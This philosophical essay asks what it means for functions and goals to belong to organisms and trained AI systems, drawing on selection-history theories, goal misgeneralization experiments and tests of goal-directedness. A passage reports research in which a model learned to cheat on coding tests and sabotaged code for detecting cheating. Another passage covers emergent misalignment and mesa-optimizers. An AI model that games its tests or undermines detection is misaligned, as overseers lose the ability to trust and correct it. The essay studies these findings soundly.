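Unfortunately, the account also assigns functions to things that have none. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, and it knocks people out because it is there, but knocking people out is not its function.

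Koons reports an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a Nazi-like regime introduces a gene into a minority it hates. The gene makes sight poor and painful, and the regime then kills every member of the minority who can see well. The gene is now common because it ruins people's sight, but it would be odd to call that its function. One could reply that the gene does serve a purpose, but the regime's rather than the victims'.

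The word "because" in the formula raises a further difficulty. What a heart does now cannot explain why it is there now, so the natural reading is that the formula refers to what earlier hearts did. Wright rejected this reading, and Ruth Millikan complained that he never explained how else a present fact could account for a present heart. Koons defends Wright by arguing that hearts' tendency to pump is a timeless general fact, and that such facts can be part of a causal explanation. Perhaps they can, but it was already true before there were any animals that a heart would pump blood, and only hearts that actually pumped could have helped to produce more hearts.

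### Copies and their ancestors

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, puts the history into the definition. Roughly, a thing has F as its *proper function* if it meets one of two conditions:

- **Copying.** It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
- **Derivation.** Something that itself has the function of doing F produced it, and normally gets F done by producing things like it.

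Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), is narrower because it covers only the parts of organisms. It defines an organ's function as whatever organs of that type did that helped its owner's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Boorse's leak meets neither definition, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and was not selected over other leaks for being better at knocking people out.

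These definitions are attractive mainly because they can explain failure. Millikan points out that a can opener may be unable to open any can and still be for opening cans. A bird of prey with very poor eyesight was a problem for Tugby's theory, because the bird may have no power to kill. On Millikan's definition, its dives are still for catching prey because such dives fed its ancestors.

History also helps to specify the "normal conditions" needed by definitions based on what an animal would do. These definitions have to leave out unusual circumstances, because a mouse tends to run from cats, but not underwater or just after swallowing cyanide. Millikan asks what the normal conditions are for a mouse called Amos. A more promising answer than average or ideal conditions is the conditions in which running away actually helped earlier mice to survive. If "normal" meant the average conditions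 for mice, and we threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, Amos's main disposition in normal conditions would be to explode. The best conditions for Amos don't work either, because he would have no cats to run from.

Traits can also lose their functions. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, even though its distant ancestors flew. Koons objects that on Millikan's theory, the eyes of blind cave fish are still for seeing. To account for such losses, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith count only recent selection. For Griffiths, the relevant period is long enough that a useless trait would probably have begun to shrink, given the mutation rate and population size.

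### The first of its kind

Some bacterium must have been the first in its line to swim towards a certain sugar, thanks to a mutation. It fed well, and its descendants now swim towards that sugar too. On Millikan's definition, their swimming is for finding the sugar, but the first bacterium's was not, because none of its ancestors had fed this way. Koons counts this against Millikan's theory.

This result is reasonable if we want to know why the tendency exists. The descendants have it because it led to sugar, and the first bacterium had it because of an error in copying DNA. But we may also want to know what the first bacterium was doing when it turned towards the sugar. It turned for the same immediate reasons as its descendants do, so it is odd to say that only the descendants were looking for sugar.

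Koons thinks that inventions raise the same problem, since a new widget would have no function until its success led people to make more. But Koons overlooks Millikan's second condition. On her view, an inventor's intention to open cans already has the function of getting cans opened, and the device gets that function from the intention. A can opener that works on a new principle can therefore be for opening cans, even if it has never opened one.

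The best-known test of these theories is Swampman, a replica with no inventor, from Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact replica of him. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denied that Swampman recognises anyone, means anything by its words or has any thoughts, because it never learned those words from the things they are about. He added in a footnote that an object made by accident or by art could come to think, given time to acquire the right kind of history.

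Millikan reaches a conclusion similar to Davidson's, but about functions in general rather than learning. The heart of an accidental double is not for pumping blood, and when the double scratches an itch, the scratching is not for anything. People who think otherwise are like people who mistake fool's gold for gold. Millikan adds that nothing about the double could be defective, because its parts are not supposed to do anything.

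Suppose that Swampman is thirsty, walks to the kitchen, finds the tap dry and tries the bathroom. It is hard to believe that this walk has no goal, and easier to believe that Swampman's heart has no function. A function is supposed to explain why a heart is there, but the lightning explains why Swampman's heart is there. A goal is supposed to explain the walk, and Swampman's present condition explains its walk as well as Davidson's would have explained his. Swampman can also fail, since it may never find a drink.

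Millikan answers that such doubles never occur, because in our world complicated things that correct their own behaviour always have the right sort of history. Present dispositions are therefore a reliable sign of purpose, much as litmus paper turning red is a reliable sign of acid but isn't what makes something an acid. This is a respectable way to define a natural kind, but if history and disposition always go together, we cannot tell from that which of them makes a walk a search for water.

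### Copying a trained network

Neural networks provide a less fanciful test. A network's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and training adjusts them. Anyone who has the trained weights can copy them. Suppose a company trains a network to sort waste and installs copies in a thousand machines because the original sorted well. Each copy meets Millikan's first condition before it has sorted anything, even though it was never trained itself. It inherits its purpose from the original, much as a bacterium does from its ancestors.

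Suppose that a random number generator happens to produce the same file. The chance of this would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹ even if the network had only 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1. A machine that used the file would sort bottles exactly as the others do. But on the selection-history account, it would not be for sorting bottles until someone kept or copied it because it sorted them. Testing its behaviour or inspecting its weights could not reveal this difference. Anyone who accepts this account therefore needs the records of a system's training, as well as the system itself, to tell what it is for.

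A more realistic engineer might generate a thousand small networks at random, test them and keep the best. This is selection without copying. Garson argues that functions don't require copying, because a function can be an activity that caused a thing to last longer than others in a population. Neurons do not reproduce, for example, but some survive longer than others because of what they do. An infant may likewise keep using a piercing cry because it brings a parent more reliably than a softer one. The standard objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson hopes to exclude the rocks by clarifying what counts as a population.

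Most training is not selection even in this wider sense. Usually, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together rather than keeping one of several rivals and discarding the rest. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that many kinds of learning are not selection processes, which is a problem for theories in which mental states get their functions from selection.

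*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a broader idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the tendency that produced it, whether through natural selection, learning from feedback or helping the system to persist. This seems better suited to trained systems, because past outcomes can explain a present tendency even if no rivals were eliminated.

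### How a reward reaches earlier behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the results. The reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it, so a later reward can seem to guide earlier actions.

Suppose that a program passes through three states, A, B and C, in that order, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. One trip through the states is an *episode*. The program stores a *value* for each state, which estimates the reward still to come. All three values start at 0. On leaving a state, the program updates its value as follows:

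new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × value of next state − old value)

The 0.5 is the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the old value. The 0.9 is the *discount*, which makes later rewards count for less. No state follows C, so C's update uses 0 for the value of the next state.

| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
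| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

In the third episode, the program updates A while the value of B is still 0.225, so the value of A becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or 0.101. This happens before the program reaches C and receives that episode's reward. If it could now choose between entering A and entering a dead end with a value of 0, it would enter A.

Every cause in this process comes before its effect. The first reward raised C's value in the first episode, C's value raised B's in the second, and B's value raised A's in the third. The second and third rewards did not affect the 0.101.

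If an engineer removes the reward after the third episode, A's value still rises to 0.253, 0.405 and 0.430 over the next three episodes before it begins to fall. The program comes to favour A more strongly even though A no longer leads to any reward. We should expect this if past rewards explain the program's behaviour and future ones do not.

### What designers want, what training rewards and what a system seeks

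At least three things could be called the goal of a trained system, and they can differ, so the reward isn't necessarily the system's goal. Suppose a company wants a robot to keep its offices tidy. Tidy offices are the *designer's purpose*. During training, the robot gets a reward for each piece of litter it drops in the bin, so the amount of litter in the bin is the *training objective*. The robot might learn to put any small, light object in the bin, including an earring left on a desk. Binning small, light objects would then be its *learned goal*, if it has one.

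Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an influential account of how a learned goal could arise. They defined an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. The learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights is an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word that they took to mean "below".

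They imagined training a program to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same rewards. If we put the trained program in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go skilfully to the red objects. The training objective can't correct this, because once training has finished, the program's behaviour depends only on its inputs and its internal state.

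Evolution can be compared to training, though Hubinger and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on the comparison. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. It produced human brains, which can plan, but few people plan to spread their genes as widely as possible, and some decide not to have children.

Whether a network is an optimiser in this sense depends on what happens inside it, so observing its behaviour is not enough to tell. The definition also excludes systems that head reliably for a target without comparing plans. A homing missile can do this, and a network might head for red objects in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective. A learned optimiser is therefore one way a trained system could have its own goal, and there may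 be others.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we should not expect trained systems to seek reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will not necessarily try to press it, because training has strengthened only its tendency to deal with rubbish.

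The program with three states favours states from which it has received reward in the past, so it is not a counterexample, even though its values are estimates of reward. If we add a fourth state, D, which gives a reward of 100 but which the program has never visited, D's value is 0 and the program has no tendency to go there. A more capable system might go to D, because it could read about D and work out that going there would bring a large reward. Turner accepted that some systems might come to seek reward. The argument shows only that training a system with rewards is not enough to make reward its goal, and that seems right.

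### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of a learned goal that differs from the training objective. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the trained program, or *agent*, on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place.

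The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. They also considered whether it was heading for the wall, but further tests supported the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right.

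Other experiments produced different kinds of mistake:

- **Place.** The researchers trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway.
- **Colour.** They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, although its training had favoured neither colour nor shape.
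- **Means.** They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing.

The result with the keys resembles the three-state example, in which earlier steps gained value from what used to follow them.

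When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that used a different algorithm came to go for the coin after it continued learning in the test levels, without any information about rewards there. These remedies are encouraging, but to vary the training in the right way, a designer must first notice that the coin is always at the end of the level.

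Philosophers had already discussed the same ambiguity in frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor asked us to suppose that in the frog's surroundings all such things are flies and all flies are such things. A history of catching flies is then also a history of catching small, dark, moving things, so that history doesn't seem to determine which of the two the frog's brain is supposed to detect.

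Millikan and Neander disagree about what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at something. Millikan argues that it represents food, because snapping helped earlier frogs only when it fed them. Neander argues that it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes cannot detect whether a thing is nutritious, and natural selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had.

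Millikan and Neander were writing about what the frog represents, but we can extend their answers to the agent in CoinRun. Millikan's approach suggests that the agent's goal is the coin, because only the coin earned a reward. Neander's suggests that the goal is the right-hand end, because the agent's movements mostly responded to direction rather than to the coin. So the selection-history account does not give a single answer. Neander's approach fits what the agent does in the new levels, but only because it depends on what the agent's tendencies were sensitive to.

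### The same rewards can produce different tendencies

A large language model has a more complicated history than a frog or a game-playing agent. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Further training often rewards it for answers that people prefer, or that get high scores from a second model trained on people's preferences.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that this further training can give the model functions that concern the world, not just text. Two works from 2026 are more sceptical. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that before the further training, the model's internal states represent only which words tend to occur together, and that this training then redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the model's connection with the world derives from the people who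 rate its answers. Unlike natural selection, which shaped animals to feed and flee, training shapes language models to produce suitable language.

The same question arises about a model's goals. Suppose doctors rate a model's medical answers and approve of exactly the true ones. A tendency to give true answers would earn the same rewards as a tendency to give answers that doctors approve of, just as going for the coin and going right did in CoinRun. We could tell which tendency the model had only from a case in which the doctors were wrong.

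Experiments in 2025 went further and produced different tendencies from the same rewarded behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating, for example by making a program stop early in a way that the automatic tests counted as a success. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

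In another version, the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as often, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar contrast earlier that year, in *Emergent Misalignment*, without using rewards. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. The training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

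A list of the outputs that training strengthened is therefore not enough to determine what tendencies a system has acquired. A defender of the selection-history account can rightly reply that the instructions and requests are part of the history too. But they mattered because they changed how the model behaved in new situations, and the researchers had to test its present dispositions to discover that.

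### When history and disposition disagree

If the agent in CoinRun runs past the coin and reaches the wall, it has failed when its goal is defined as what earned the rewards, but succeeded when its goal is defined as what it is now disposed to reach.

The coin explains why the agent tends to move right, because moving right used to lead to the coin. But to explain why it ran past the coin in this level, or predict what it will do in the next one, we have to mention the right-hand end. Since a goal has to explain the behaviour directed at it, the agent's learned goal is the right-hand end.

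We already judge people this way. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, yet nobody would say that a couple using contraception are trying and failing to have a child.

Damaged animals seem to support the opposite answer. If a homing pigeon lost its magnetic sense and flew in circles, we would naturally say that it was trying to get home, even though it was no longer disposed to get there. But the pigeon would probably still have a disposition that favours home, since it would land if it saw its loft. If the damage were so severe that the pigeon treated its loft like any other building, it would be better to say that it no longer had the goal of getting home, although its brain still had the function of getting it there.

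Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, combines the two kinds of account differently. He uses the word *homestates* for the states that a system tends to reach by adjusting to disturbances. A part of an animal has a function if earlier parts like it helped the animal's ancestors reach their homestates, and if this helps explain why the part exists. A wing can therefore have a function that it is too badly damaged to perform. Capraru reserves the word "purpose" for things with the right history, so he does not think that tending towards a homestate is enough to have one. But he has to describe what a system tends to reach before he can identify which past effects count. It is natural to call that state the system's goal, and to use history to explain the functions of the parts that help bring it about.

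A system's training history is useful evidence about its learned goal, even if it does not determine that goal. As with the heater, a trained system's behaviour often fits more than one description of its goal. An engineer who knows that the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level can infer that the agent might be seeking the coin, the wall or the right-hand end, and then build levels that put these in different places.

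## Testing AI behaviour for goals

An engineer who moves the coin away from the end of the level is using the idea of a goal to make a prediction. If the agent's goal is to reach the coin, it should go to the coin's new location. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the success of such predictions is what justifies talk of goals.

Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We could use physics to work out how the parts of an alarm clock will move, but it is easier to assume that the clock will work as designed and ring at seven. Most people can do neither with a chess program, but they can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett called this third method the *intentional stance*. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that a system has beliefs and desires if the method predicts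 its behaviour reliably and over a wide range of situations.

On this view, it does not matter whether the chess program has any thoughts about winning. But the method can look too easy to apply, since we could also predict that a stone will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. Dennett answered that this supposition gains us nothing, because we could make the same prediction without it. Since 2022, several groups of AI researchers have tried to turn this rough idea into exact tests.

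### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its *policy*, the rule by which it acts, if its actions affected the world differently.

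Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25 per cent of the time. The chances for left and right then swap. After enough trials to learn about the ice, a mouse that is after the cheese will start to choose left, while a mouse that merely has a habit of choosing right will keep doing so.

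The same method can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose an experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If changes in the ice then don't affect the mouse's choice, the mouse had wanted to be on the right only because of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues connect their definition with Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. The mouse gets the cheese after it chooses, yet its choice depends on where the cheese will probably be. On earlier trials, the mouse learned the general rule that links choices to cheese, and that learning affects its choice now. This looks like backward causation only if we confuse the rule with the cheese on the current trial. If we secretly move the cheese on a single trial, the mouse will go the same way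 as usual, although the outcome is different. A mouse that slips and gets nothing can meet the definition as easily as one that eats, because the definition concerns what the mouse would do if the rule were different.

This criterion is stricter than requiring self-correction. If someone connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder. The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy usually does not adapt.

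This seems too strict as an account of which things have goals. A homing missile with its fins wired backwards would steer away from the aircraft, but that is no reason to deny that an ordinary missile has the goal of hitting it. Adapting to new consequences is more plausibly a sign that a system pursues its goal especially flexibly. Some systems with fixed weights can also adapt in this way. If we tell a language model that two commands have swapped their effects, it can often swap the commands without further training.

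The result also depends on what the researcher includes in the model. If we leave out the cheese and record only where the mouse ends up, the method will identify being on the right as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice.

### Scoring a mouse's choices

The criterion in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's emphasis on prediction and proposes a measure that comes in degrees. The measure uses a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing it optimises that function.

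Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and then takes one of two paths. There is no ice this time. We calculate its score as follows:

1. Choose a utility function.
2. Work out how mice with that utility function would behave at every level of skill. At each level, assume that they choose as randomly as they can while still getting that much utility on average, so that we assume nothing else about them.
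3. Find the level of skill that best predicts the real mouse's choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

For a single decision, the second step gives path *d* the probability

q(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′)),

where U is the utility that a path leads to and the sum is over all the paths. The number β stands for skill. When β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and when β is very large it almost always takes the path to the cheese. If there are *n* paths, the score is

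max over β of the average of [log₂ q(d) − log₂(1/n)],

with the average taken over the paths that the real mouse chooses.

For a mouse that takes the cheese path 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction comes from a model mouse that also takes it 80 per cent of the time. The score is therefore

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the score is 0.19 and the highest possible score is 0.69. In bits, the highest possible score for a choice between two paths is 1.

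| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

We can read the score as the strength of the evidence that the mouse is not choosing at random. If it takes the cheese path in 16 of 20 trials, the evidence adds up to 20 × 0.28, or about 5.6 bits, so those choices are about 47 times as probable under the 80 per cent hypothesis as under random choice. Longer tasks can have much higher scores because each decision can add evidence.

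A mouse that takes the cheese path only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.28, because β can be negative. The score shows that the cheese affects which path the mouse takes, but not whether the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the mouse. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right scores 1 bit for pursuing the cheese and 1 bit for going right. The same was true of the agent in CoinRun during training, when its two possible goals also coincided. If we then put the cheese on the left half the time, the mouse still scores 1 bit for going right but 0 for pursuing the cheese. So the measure can separate the two goals, but only if the tester thinks to vary where the cheese is.

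This measure is less good at separating a goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Each score uses the utility function that fits best. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting years for the outcome, but they can't infer from a high score for the intermediate state whether the system wants that state for its own sake.

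Finally, we have to score a language model on outcomes that its text brings about. Scoring it on the text itself would tell us little, because any program that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets a perfect score for the "goal" of producing exactly the responses it produces.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A mouse that often misses the cheese might not care about it, or might just have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They defined goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

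(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one of their tasks, a language model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest tower it can. It can measure each block as many times as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 per cent. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the tower it would build if it measured every block that well and chose the two that seemed tallest.

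Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random total 16 cm on average. If the model can measure well enough to average 18.7 cm, but its towers average 17.8 cm, it achieves 1.8 cm of a possible 2.7 cm gain over random choice, so it scores 1.8/2.7, or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

There were three other tasks:

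- **Thinking.** The model learns the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- **Building.** It must also build the two towers move by move. Each move has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction.
- **Everything together.** It must measure the blocks, plan the two towers and build them.

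The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

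Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length was not the main problem. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

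The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models as well as the tasks. But it measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be putting little effort into building the tallest tower, or it could be fully pursuing a mixture of height and speed, and its score would be the same. The score would also fail to detect a model that was equally careless about everything, since its carelessness in the single-block task would look like a lack of ability.

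Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, could find its way through grids to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not have to explore or remember anything. It chose the best move less often when the grid was larger or had more walls, but rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the goal square and not just moving in a habitual direction, as the agent in CoinRun did.

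Keys caused more trouble, because the model often picked them up when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

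One explanation is that the model has a weak goal of collecting keys, as the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests seemed to. Another is that its only goal is to reach the goal square, but it sometimes mistakenly treats the key as necessary. This would be understandable, since the instructions mentioned keys and doors. If the model still went out of its way for keys when the instructions stated plainly that the grid had no doors, the first explanation would be more likely.

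### Was the collision intentional?

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether a self-driving car was trying to hit someone. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed a way to find out from the car's policy. They describe the situation as a *Markov decision process*, which is a list of possible states and actions, together with the probability of each next state after each action. A computer can then calculate the probability of a collision under the car's own policy, under the policy most likely to cause one and under the policy least likely to. From these come two numbers:

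- intention quotient = (car's probability − lowest probability) / (highest probability − lowest probability)
- scope of agency = highest probability − lowest probability

Suppose the car's policy gives a 50 per cent chance of a collision, and other policies could have given anything from 10 to 60 per cent. The intention quotient is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the scope of agency is 0.5. If the scope is close to zero, a high quotient means little, because the car could hardly have affected what happened.

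In the researchers' simulated example, a car hit a pedestrian at a crossing where the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18. The researchers required at least 0.75 and 0.5 respectively for evidence of intention, so they generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the car had an average quotient of 0.86 and a scope of 0.52, which met both requirements. A second car had a quotient of 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. A third had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence that it did not intend to hit the pedestrian.

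The intention quotient measures behaviour, but its name comes from an older kind of AI program, in which programmers wrote beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly into the code. An intention in such a program was a set of states that it was committed to reaching, and investigators could look it up. Most programs that learn from data have no such list, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues look for behaviour that would make sense if the program had one. Intention also matters for the law, since it seems reasonable to hold the maker of a car that hits people on purpose to a higher standard than the maker of one that hits them by accident. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the two numbers as tools for deciding who is responsible after a system has caused harm.

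But the quotient is at most evidence of an intention. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that someone who intends a result must believe that their actions are a good way to bring it about, and that we cannot tell from a policy what the car believes. Consider a car that never brakes because it cannot detect pedestrians. In many situations, it is about as likely to hit someone as a car that is trying to, so it would have a high quotient, although we would call it dangerous and not murderous. To tell the two cars apart, we need a case in which the car has to change what it is doing to hit the pedestrian. If a pedestrian were about to step out late, a car trying to hit them would slow down and wait, while the car that cannot detect them would drive past.

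### The missing cheese and the black hole

All these tests produce numbers, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the numbers measure only how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, not an objective property. They begin with variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. Random movement is also optimal if there is a black hole instead of cheese and the mouse will fall into it whichever way it goes. A test that counts optimal behaviour as goal-directed would then imply that the mouse is trying to fall into the black hole.

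MacDermott and colleagues had already proved a result that covers the missing cheese. If a system's decisions have no effect on a utility function, its score for that function is zero, however it behaves. When every policy does equally well, the only model mouse in step 2 chooses at random, so it can't predict the real mouse any better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so every mouse is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true, but it doesn't undermine the measure, because a score of zero means there is no evidence that any of the mice has that goal.

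Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that the proof covers the black hole, since the mouse does affect which way it falls in. But if both ways of falling in have the same utility, every policy again does equally well, and the score is still zero. The formula that Everitt and colleagues use would require dividing by zero, because the best result and the random result would be the same. The intention quotient has the same problem, although a scope of agency of zero at least shows that we shouldn't rely on the quotient.

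The missing cheese raises a more serious problem. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of a maze with no cheese in it is surely looking for cheese, and the person who walks to the dry tap is trying to get a drink. Both score zero because neither can affect whether they get what they want. The proof makes the problem worse. MacDermott and colleagues take it to mean that nothing is ever goal-directed towards an outcome it can't influence, which is false as a claim about goals.

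We can easily avoid this conclusion by treating the score as evidence, as they recommend elsewhere. We can put cheese in the maze on half the trials, without letting the mouse know in advance which ones. If the mouse finds the cheese whenever there is some, and behaves the same way on the other trials up to the point where it would have found some, this is good evidence that it was looking for cheese on those trials too. But this solution only works if we could set up a situation in which the goal is achievable. It does not help with the people who tried to square the circle, because they could not have succeeded in any situation.

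### Which cheese, and whose goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. We can always add another detail, and we need some way to tell whether it is part of the goal.

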